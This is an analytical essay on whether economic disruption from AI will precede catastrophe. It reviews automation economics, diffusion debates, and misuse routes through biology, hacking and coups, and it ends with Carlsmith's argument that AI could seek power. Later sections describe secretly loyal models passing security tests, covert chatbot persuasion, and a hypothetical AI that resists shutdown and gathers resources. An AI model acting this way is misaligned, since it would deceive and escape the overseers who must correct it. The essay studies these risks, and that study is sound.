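In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it fully took over research and development (R&D), and that automating ordinary jobs would contribute more to growth. They were disputing the view of several people who run AI companies, who expect science to be the main way AI benefits the world. Amodei has written about faster progress in biology, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has talked about curing all diseases.

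Erdil and Barnett first estimated how much R&D now contributes to productivity growth. American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits privately funded R&D with about 0.2 percentage points of that, and Erdil and Barnett used an academic estimate to add another 0.2 points for public research. Together, these account for about 20% of the growth. Around half of the growth came from capital deepening, or giving each worker more equipment, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

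They then asked which uses of AI would earn the most. A 1% increase in all labour raises American output by about 0.6%, which they put at roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A company that makes a discovery keeps only part of its value, because other companies benefit too. So AI developers should make more money from systems that do routine office work than from systems that do science.

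These figures are good evidence about where most of the economic value lies, but weaker evidence about what AI would automate first. Research could be automated first even if it is a small part of the economy, particularly research into AI itself. Erdil and Barnett accept that automating all R&D and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

Erdil and Barnett next argue that research takes more than reasoning. O*NET, an American database of occupations, lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. They judged that 6 of these, including writing journal articles and applying for grants, need only abstract reasoning. The other 8 include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes. Of the five most important tasks, they judged only one to be pure reasoning. They also had a language model, GPT-4.5, classify the tasks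 of 12 research occupations, and found a similar pattern.

To replace such a scientist completely, AI would need to handle physical objects, use ordinary software, work with colleagues and manage long projects. AI with all those abilities could do most other jobs too. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI to have taken many of the more routine ones by then.

The argument works much better for laboratory science than for AI research. AI researchers do most of their work at a computer, and much of it is programming and mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest. An AI system could be able to do their jobs but unable to prepare a tissue sample. Since AI research is the kind of research most likely to lead to a sudden loss of control, Erdil and Barnett needed a separate argument for it.

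### Could AI research run away on its own?

If AI could do AI research, it might improve its own software, run more copies of itself on the same chips, and use those copies to improve the software again. Erdil and Barnett call this a software-only singularity. In earlier work, they estimated that it was about as likely as not if progress depended only on researchers' effort. But researchers also need computing power to run experiments.

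What happens then depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model with equal weight on each input, research output is

R = (½E^ρ + ½T^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here E is the amount of experimentation and T is the amount of thinking, both set to 1 at the start. If σ is 0.7 and E stays fixed, ten times as much thinking makes research about 2.4 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 3.7 times as fast. Even unlimited thinking can't make it more than about 5 times as fast. If σ is 1 or more, additional thinking can speed up research without limit.

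Erdil and Barnett took the figure of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that a value this low would stop a software-only singularity before efficiency had improved tenfold. To go further, AI companies would need more chips. AI could help make them, but only if firms used it throughout the semiconductor industry and probably in that industry's suppliers. A runaway improvement in AI would therefore need widespread automation first.

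They also pointed out that the computing power used for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter. They added that researchers have been automating parts of their work for decades, with software libraries and laboratory equipment, without causing an explosion of discoveries.

They admitted that all this evidence was of low quality. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, and a factory is not much like an AI company. They could not rule out a σ of 1 or more. Even a ceiling might not provide much safety. If AI research ran five times as fast for a year, the company would make five years of progress, which could be enough to produce a dangerous system even if the process then stalled.

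Erdil and Barnett concluded that the takeoff would probably be "diffuse and salient", meaning that automation would transform a large share of the economy instead of staying within research, and that most people would notice, for example because AI had displaced workers on a large scale. They expected several disruptive waves of automation before AI brought explosive growth or rapid medical progress. Public opinion about AI would change profoundly as jobs disappeared over several years or even decades, so governments would make their hardest decisions about AI when most voters already cared about it.

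### Diffusion over decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will transform the economy abruptly. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly but took decades to do so.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. Progress at one stage can be quick while the next is slow. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because the large gains came only when they redesigned their factories around production lines. Workers needed different training, and managers had to experiment to learn how to organise them.

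Products can be slow to develop too. The program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades to develop, because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Many organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so AI systems can't simply read it.

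AI's rapid uptake is only weak evidence against slow diffusion. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas only 20% had adopted personal computers within three years. But chatbots can be free, unlike early computers, and these figures include people who ask one question a month. A stronger objection is that AI may require less change to workplaces than electricity did. Factories had to be rebuilt for electricity, but an AI system that could do a remote worker's whole job might use the same software and take instructions by email. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, disputes six claims, the first of which is that diffusion will be slow. Another critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that diffusion can be slow, especially where safety is at stake, but argues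 that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact.

Erdil and Barnett expect large-scale disruption to come before the most dramatic effects of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that both the benefits and the risks come mainly from deploying AI, so the obstacles that delay the benefits should also delay the risks. If they are right, a calm economy would be fairly reassuring about safety.

But slow diffusion doesn't protect against every danger, as they have since made clear. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so someone could accept one and reject the other. Their safety argument is mainly that people can keep control of AI without first making sure it shares human goals. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) adds that an attacker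 doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The risk of misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

An AI company can give its own researchers a new model as soon as training ends, without winning over customers or getting a regulator's approval. This counts as deployment in Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, but it involves almost none of the delays they describe.

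Narayanan (2026) restated the theory in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers. He said it holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He takes that possibility seriously, but doesn't think it would quickly transform the economy or produce superintelligence. A new cancer drug would still need clinical trials, for example, which often take 10 to 15 years.

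He also reported that over about two years AI agents had become much more capable but only five or ten percentage points more reliable. An agent that completes 70% of tasks is useful if it always succeeds at the same ones, because an employer can assign it just those tasks. If its failures are unpredictable, the employer has to check all its work. And in software engineering, writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work to begin with. If AI made that third instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, engineers would finish projects only 1.5 times as fast.

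In October, Narayanan was still defending his view on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). In the original essay, he and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are now in doubt, and an AI system good at both tasks would be better placed to gain power.

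AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026 (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) found that ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems were statistically tied. A tie is compatible with the prediction, but the professionals had been far ahead in spring 2025. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people often give to charity willingly, so a donation isn't clearly against the donor's interests.

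### Three possible sequences

AI might also change something other than the economy first. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* describes three possible sequences:

| Sequence | What changes first | The world when the most advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | Very little, until a breakthrough leads to rapid self-improvement | Much like today's, with the same institutions in charge |
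| Turbocharged economy | AI speeds up growth in many industries and makes large numbers of people redundant | Richer and more unequal, with practice in handling capable AI |
| Epistemics first | AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate | Either much better informed or widely misled |

Erdil and Barnett's argument supports the second sequence, and Forethought cites it for this. Forethought's own researchers tentatively expect AI to change how people understand the world and make decisions before there is anything like superintelligence. In the third sequence, people would have plenty of warning that AI was changing society, though not necessarily from employment or growth figures. The forecasting results fit this sequence fairly well, since AI has caught up with professional forecasters without putting many people out of work.

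Forethought doubts the silent explosion for three main reasons. Today's AI systems already seem close to being able to cause important changes. Technologies rarely improve in large jumps, so the systems just before the most powerful ones should be able to change a great deal. And people can adopt a technology very quickly once it becomes good or cheap enough. Smartphones and automatic translation went from niche to everyday use in less than a decade, and about a billion people were using chatbots every week roughly three years after ChatGPT's launch.

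The first two reasons closely resemble Christiano's. The third helps only if the final stage of AI development is slow, because a technology that spreads in just under a decade is fast by historical standards, and an intelligence explosion could be over in a year. Forethought describes the silent sequence as unusually dangerous and doesn't think preparing for it is clearly wrong, but thinks it gets too much attention, partly because a world like today's is easier to picture.

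### AI research in 2026

Erdil and Barnett wrote before AI was doing much research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings.

A rise of that size in six months is evidence against the idea that AI must automate ordinary jobs first. Narayanan, who is on the other side of the debate, had been writing about how lawyers and journalists should adapt to AI, but found that software engineers and AI researchers were having to adapt before them.

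The figure is still far from the full automation that Erdil and Barnett were writing about. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate is higher, with Anthropic progressing at about twice its historical rate, perhaps because AI also helps with work that people lead. But a doubling is well below the fivefold ceiling in the example above, so it doesn't show whether a shortage of experiments would eventually stop the acceleration.

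Some parts of research seem much harder to hand over to AI than others. Infobae (October 2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, reported from a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Yet AI was leading only about a quarter of the research. This fits Narayanan's view that writing code is not the main bottleneck. It also shows that AI can take over a large part of a research job without being able to do all of it.

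Despite the evidence, Erdil does not think an explosion is the most likely outcome. In the November 2026 debate that Patel summarised, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. That would leave about 14 years for the disruptive waves that he and Barnett predicted. But he gives an explosion a 20% chance, and if it happened before 2029, the waves would have to arrive within about two years to serve as a warning.

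### "Usually first" and "necessarily first"

Disruption is a precondition only if any AI able to cause a catastrophe could also do a great deal of ordinary work, and employers would already have put it to that work. Erdil and Barnett give reasons to believe the first condition. The second is doubtful if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, employers can take decades to use what AI can already do. Someone who accepted both arguments might expect AI to become capable of research, strategy and office work while most offices had barely changed.

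Companies and governments also have some choice about the order, so economic disruption doesn't have to come first. A company could keep its best system for its own research instead of selling it. Forethought suggests that people could speed up some uses of AI, such as tools for coordination, so that they arrive before superintelligence.

Most people who argue that economic disruption would come first don't claim that it must. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano gave about a one in three chance to a fast takeoff even while he was arguing for a slow one. His recent takeover forecast goes further, because a takeover in 2027 would almost certainly come before the four-year doubling of world output that he once expected to see first. If output has grown by about 3% a year since the end of 2023, it would have to grow by more than 80% in 2027 to complete such a doubling by the end of that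 year.

Even if disruption is likely to come first, much of the risk could still come without that warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that disruption comes first and a 20% chance of a silent explosion. Suppose also that catastrophe follows in 10% of the disruptive cases and, because society is less prepared, in 30% of the silent ones. The disruptive cases then contribute 8 percentage points to a total risk of 14%, and the silent ones contribute the other 6, or 43% of the total.

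## What could people do on purpose with AI while the economy is stable?

Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe needs AI to help with only one project, and can start as soon as a good enough model is available. A deliberate attack is therefore an obvious way that a catastrophe could happen without economic warning. An engineered disease could cause mass death, a cyberattack could disable essential systems, and a small group could use AI to seize power and take control of the future away from everyone else. None of these obviously requires economic upheaval first, but all face other obstacles, and the evidence that AI removes those obstacles is uneven.

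### Engineered disease

A deliberate pandemic would require someone willing to cause it, a dangerous pathogen, the laboratory work to produce it, a release, and a disease that spread faster than health authorities could contain it. As in the weapons route Chin described, none of these requires economic disruption. If anything, the attacker would rely on a working economy, because laboratories buy their equipment and materials from ordinary suppliers.

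AI could matter most by making laboratory work easier for people who have never done it. By early 2025, models already did very well on written biology tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. But these tests don't measure whether a model can help someone do experiments, and the few earlier trials in real laboratories were short or had at most ten participants.

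Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

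Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but chance could plausibly explain the gap. The AI group also tended to get further before failing, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

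The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into virologists, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

One common explanation for the result is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people get from practice and struggle to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which fits that explanation. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. It also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large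 part of the problem, the trial probably understates how much a novice could do with AI today.

AI already helps a great deal with biology done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate. On three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards.

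An attacker would still need skill, materials and some way of testing the result. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that skill is the weakest of these protections, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory techniques. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected. But only about one participant in 17 completed the core tasks, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants could do each task separately. An attacker would have to arrange all of this in secret and combine the tasks into one project.

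Testing might be harder still, because laboratory experiments are a poor guide to how a disease would spread among people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and qualified scientists, and worked on biological weapons for several years in the early 1990s. But its biological attacks killed nobody, and it turned to nerve gas.

These obstacles matter less for professional scientists, who already have laboratories and know how to use them. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* suggests that AI agents could "raise the ceiling" for such people by letting them try far more designs. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases disclosed by Anthropic in September in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. Researchers can have legitimate reasons for such work, so the cases don't establish that anyone was planning an attack, but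 they suggest that studies of novices miss some of the people who matter most.

Even modest help could matter if enough people tried. Suppose 100 people a year attempted an attack and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year would be about 1%. If AI made each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to about 1.4%. If AI also made the project look easy enough that ten times as many people tried, the chance would be about 13%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a laboratory trial can't settle the question, since it doesn't measure how many people would try.

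If an attack with a contagious pathogen succeeded, it could easily reach catastrophic scale, because each infected person could infect others. Engineered disease is therefore a credible route to mass death that doesn't require economic disruption. AI may be able to help with such an attack before it transforms the economy, since models that let novices outperform experts on biology problems existed before AI had caused any large-scale economic disruption. It is much less certain whether models can also enable an attacker to complete the laboratory work.

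### Breaking into computer systems

To cause a catastrophe by hacking, an attacker would have to find a flaw, get into a network, spread through it, take over something people depend on, and keep it out of action long enough for people to die. As with disease, none of these steps requires the economy to have changed, but with hacking, AI has already done most of the early steps by itself in tests.

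In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release generally. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in a very wide range of software on its own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then ran two kinds of test on it, which it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level versions. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

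The harder kind of test imitates a whole attack. The institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved equipment that controls industrial processes. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to pass through first, so its failure is only weak evidence that industrial equipment was safe.

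A newer version soon succeeded where the earlier one had failed. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) reported in May that it captured the company network in six of ten attempts and completed the industrial simulation in three of ten.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high rate. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 97%.

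That calculation assumes that nobody responds to the failures. The simulated networks had no security staff and few defensive tools, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, a clumsy first attempt might alert staff, who could then block the next nine. The institute also gave the model initial access to the network. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once inside, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Some models have since broken into real companies' systems during tests, but those break-ins don't show how the models would do against a power grid whose operators were fighting back.

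### Weaknesses in cryptography

A software company can usually repair a flaw once it knows about it. A flaw in cryptography could be much worse, because a huge number of systems rely on the same few mathematical methods. Digital signatures, for example, let a computer check that an update really comes from the company that made the software. Someone who could forge them might be able to pass off a malicious program as a genuine update on many machines at once.

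AI has become good at finding such weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers announced that they had used Mythos Preview to find two new attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI revealed that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These flaws are mathematical, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They also said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect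 the government's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies are now moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography is imminent. That seems right for the next few weeks or months. After that, it depends on whether other people find the same weaknesses before everyone has switched to safer cryptography. The companies clearly think this could happen, since they point out in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing research.

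The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July that AI became good at breaking codes at about the best possible time, because the world was already replacing its old ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). New codes that survive attacks by AI would also deserve more trust. Green's optimism depends on AI leaving intact at least some of the hard mathematical problems that cryptographers rely on.

### Defenders have AI too

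The cryptography findings fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* that a tool for finding flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Defenders can often use it first, because a company can search its own software before releasing it. They pointed out that earlier automated tools had tended to help defenders more.

Central banks' security experts have also been hopeful. In a survey the Bank for International Settlements published in 2024, they thought the benefits of generative AI for security outweighed its risks, and most of their banks had adopted it or planned to. They expected it to help them detect attacks and respond to them faster, but also to make scams more convincing. The survey recorded only expectations, and it came out about two years before Mythos Preview.

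The main weakness in this argument is that finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies had signed an open letter saying that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. The letter singled out hospitals and water treatment plants. Some signatories sell security products and so benefit from the alarm, but a hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff might take years to install a fix that a large AI company could install in a week.

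Money also matters, because Mythos Preview's results kept improving as the UK institute let it use more computation, up to the limit of the tests. Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's argument that security has therefore become a spending contest, in which defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. A small water company would lose that contest to a hostile government, but it can also benefit from other defenders' work. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, whereas attackers have to break into each target separately.

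A successful attack is also still far from a catastrophe. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide. That is ten times the threshold in California's law, but the attack came nowhere near causing mass death. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand.

An attack that killed millions would have to last much longer. If a large region lost electricity for several weeks, people could run out of clean water, and hospitals could run out of fuel for their generators. To cause this, attackers would have to hit many systems with different designs at once and do damage faster than engineers could repair it. The UK institute's tests don't measure any of that. A smaller attack on military systems might instead provoke a war, whose scale would depend on what governments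 did next. Cyberattack is a less convincing example than disease of a catastrophe that needs no economic disruption, because more of the steps to catastrophe are missing, even though the missing steps aren't economic.

### Replacing the people a ruler needs

A dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and both can refuse. In August 1991, the heads of the Soviet army, police and security service tried to take over the government. The commandos they expected to storm the Russian parliament building refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

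In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a Forethought report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, that AI could remove this protection in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else. The head of an AI company could train its models to be secretly loyal, and those models could pass security tests, enter military use and later help overthrow the government. Or a few people with sole access to the most capable AI could use it for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design until they were powerful enough to attempt a coup.

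*AI-Enabled Coups* argues that these dangers exist even in established democracies. A general who wants to overthrow an elected government today has to recruit other people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. If AI loyal to the general could replace enough of these people, the general might need only a few accomplices, or none.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives an example in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next AI system before anyone outside can use it, and gradually turn it to their own purposes. No customer could have used that system to replace staff yet. The group's advantage comes from its exclusive access, so this kind of coup would work best with AI that had had little effect on the economy.

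AI might also have to replace only a small number of people. Coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside. Three battalions might have 3,000 soldiers, and the United States has about 160 million workers, so replacing that many soldiers would affect about one job in 53,000. Also replacing a few hundred senior officials, communications staff and intelligence analysts would hardly change the total. Even if all of them lost their jobs in one month, the unemployment rate would not noticeably change.

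Replacing soldiers takes machines as well as software. Somebody would have to build robots or drones that could control a capital city, and armies buy equipment slowly. This would be a serious obstacle in the near future, and it might give other people a chance to notice. But the purchases would show up in the defence budget, not in wages or growth.

A better objection is that taking power is easier than keeping it. In March 1920 rebel troops captured Berlin and declared a new government. Civil servants refused to work for it, a general strike shut down much of the country, and the new government fell after four days. Loyal robots in place of the troops might not have saved it. To defeat a general strike by replacing the strikers, AI would have to be able to run power stations, railways and much else, which would be an enormous economic disruption.

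However, a ruler might not need to replace the strikers. Dictators have kept power for decades over people who did nearly all the work, by watching them, punishing dissent and rewarding supporters. AI could do much of the watching, and a relatively small force that never refused orders could do the punishing. So the argument that only a few key roles matter is strongest for the coup, still fairly strong for holding power afterward, and weaker for permanent disempowerment, since dictators die and their allies fall out. AI might help a regime survive those events, but nobody has tested this. Even if permanent control required automating most work, that could happen years after the coup.

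These scenarios also assume AI that is better than human experts at several difficult tasks. Such AI might be changing the economy at about the same time. Those changes could give some warning of a coup, though the coup would not depend on them.

Governments often protect themselves from their own armies by dividing armed force among several bodies, so that no one commander controls it all. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies this idea to AI and concludes that dividing control helps only if no single group can block every way of recovering control. If the army, the police and the courts all used models from one company, their separation might offer little protection. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that AI companies check their models for secret loyalties.

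*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* also points out that a ruler who uses AI to avoid depending on officials may come to depend on whoever supplies the AI. Power could then change hands without a coup, because officials could keep signing documents while the supplier's systems determined which options they had.

### Persuading people instead of replacing them

Conspirators who couldn't replace an important official might try to win that person over, and they might also try to persuade the public to accept the new government. Recent experiments give a good idea of how persuasive AI is in conversation and how hard it is to use that ability on a whole population.

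*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. It is an updated version of the study that tested AI against charity canvassers. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system for around 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

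| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. Many of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place, but they were still about four points behind afterwards.

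AI won mainly by writing more. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

The donation result came from the fourth experiment, in which participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7p more, and those who talked to AI gave about 21p more.

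But the effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the conversation, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

The participants had also agreed to have these conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion that people hadn't agreed to. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' existing views on universal basic income whenever it could bring the subject up naturally. Others used a normal chatbot for the same period and then had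 one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly income by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

Part of the reason was that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The mentions were also short and not very persuasive, and users who received more of them didn't change their minds more. Although the chatbot was subtle, these users were more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it.

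A company that secretly told its chatbot to promote a coup would therefore probably gain little and might well get caught. Velez and colleagues note that outside testers could detect covert persuasion by regularly giving a chatbot the same prompts and looking for changes in its answers. They also acknowledge that a determined company could do more than they did, for example by training the model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. A shift of one point could still decide a close election, but that would not by itself put an end to elections.

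Persuading a few important people is a different problem. An official who uses AI for advice all day is already talking to it, and a coup can succeed or fail in three days, so the effect could last long enough even if it wears off in six months. But the experiments mostly used policies that people didn't feel strongly about, and the largest sacrifice anyone made was £1. An army officer deciding whether to join a coup would be risking prison or death, and would probably talk to other officers first. No experiment has tested whether AI could persuade someone to take that kind of risk.

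## Does anyone have to intend harm?

An attack or a coup begins with someone who wants to hurt people or take power. Very few people want to kill millions of others, so if every catastrophe needed such a person, keeping dangerous AI away from them would remove most of the risk. Whether it does need one depends partly on what "intend" means, because people often run three questions together:

- Must the AI be hostile to people?
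- Must any person be malicious?
- Must anyone, human or AI, aim at the catastrophe itself?

The answer can differ between the people and the AI involved in the same event. If terrorists use an obedient AI to help design a pathogen, the AI isn't hostile, but the terrorists want to kill people. If an AI system takes control from its developers to protect some goal of its own, no person has to be malicious, but the AI does intend to take control. Two governments can also end up in a nuclear war that neither wanted.

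Sienicki and Sienicki would start by asking what goals an AI system has, what it can do, and whether people could still stop it. They think it is a mistake to start with whether AI will hate humanity, because that question makes the danger seem to depend on machines developing human feelings.

### From an unintended goal to a struggle for control

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the best-known version of the argument that AI could be dangerous without being hostile. The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

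| Premise | Probability | A common objection |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands what power would let it do, and beats the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or hacking | 65% | Such AI may be much harder to build than it looks |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | Narrower tools that make no plans of their own might do most jobs |
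| Building such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that sometimes would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | Capable AI understands what people mean, so its goals may not go badly wrong |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People would notice earlier failures and correct them |
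| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A future run by AI might be a good one |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The first two premises are less controversial than they were in 2021, now that companies sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Most of the dispute is about the middle two, which concern the goals AI would have and how it would pursue them.

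Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that manages an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, A and B, but a flaw in its goal means that in certain storms it supplies only A. People in B could suffer badly, but the flaw doesn't threaten humanity.

An AI whose goal is to keep electricity flowing to A becomes more dangerous if it can plan and understands its own situation. It could then work out that more computing power would help it do this, and that it couldn't supply A if its operators switched it off. Acquiring computers and resisting shutdown would both serve its goal, although nobody gave it either aim. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to raise a share price or cure a disease. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same means.

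The AI doesn't have to hate anyone to reason this way. Carlsmith notes that if people threatened its goal or competed with it for resources, harming them might simply be useful. A chess program similarly tries to anticipate and counter its opponent's moves without bearing any ill will.

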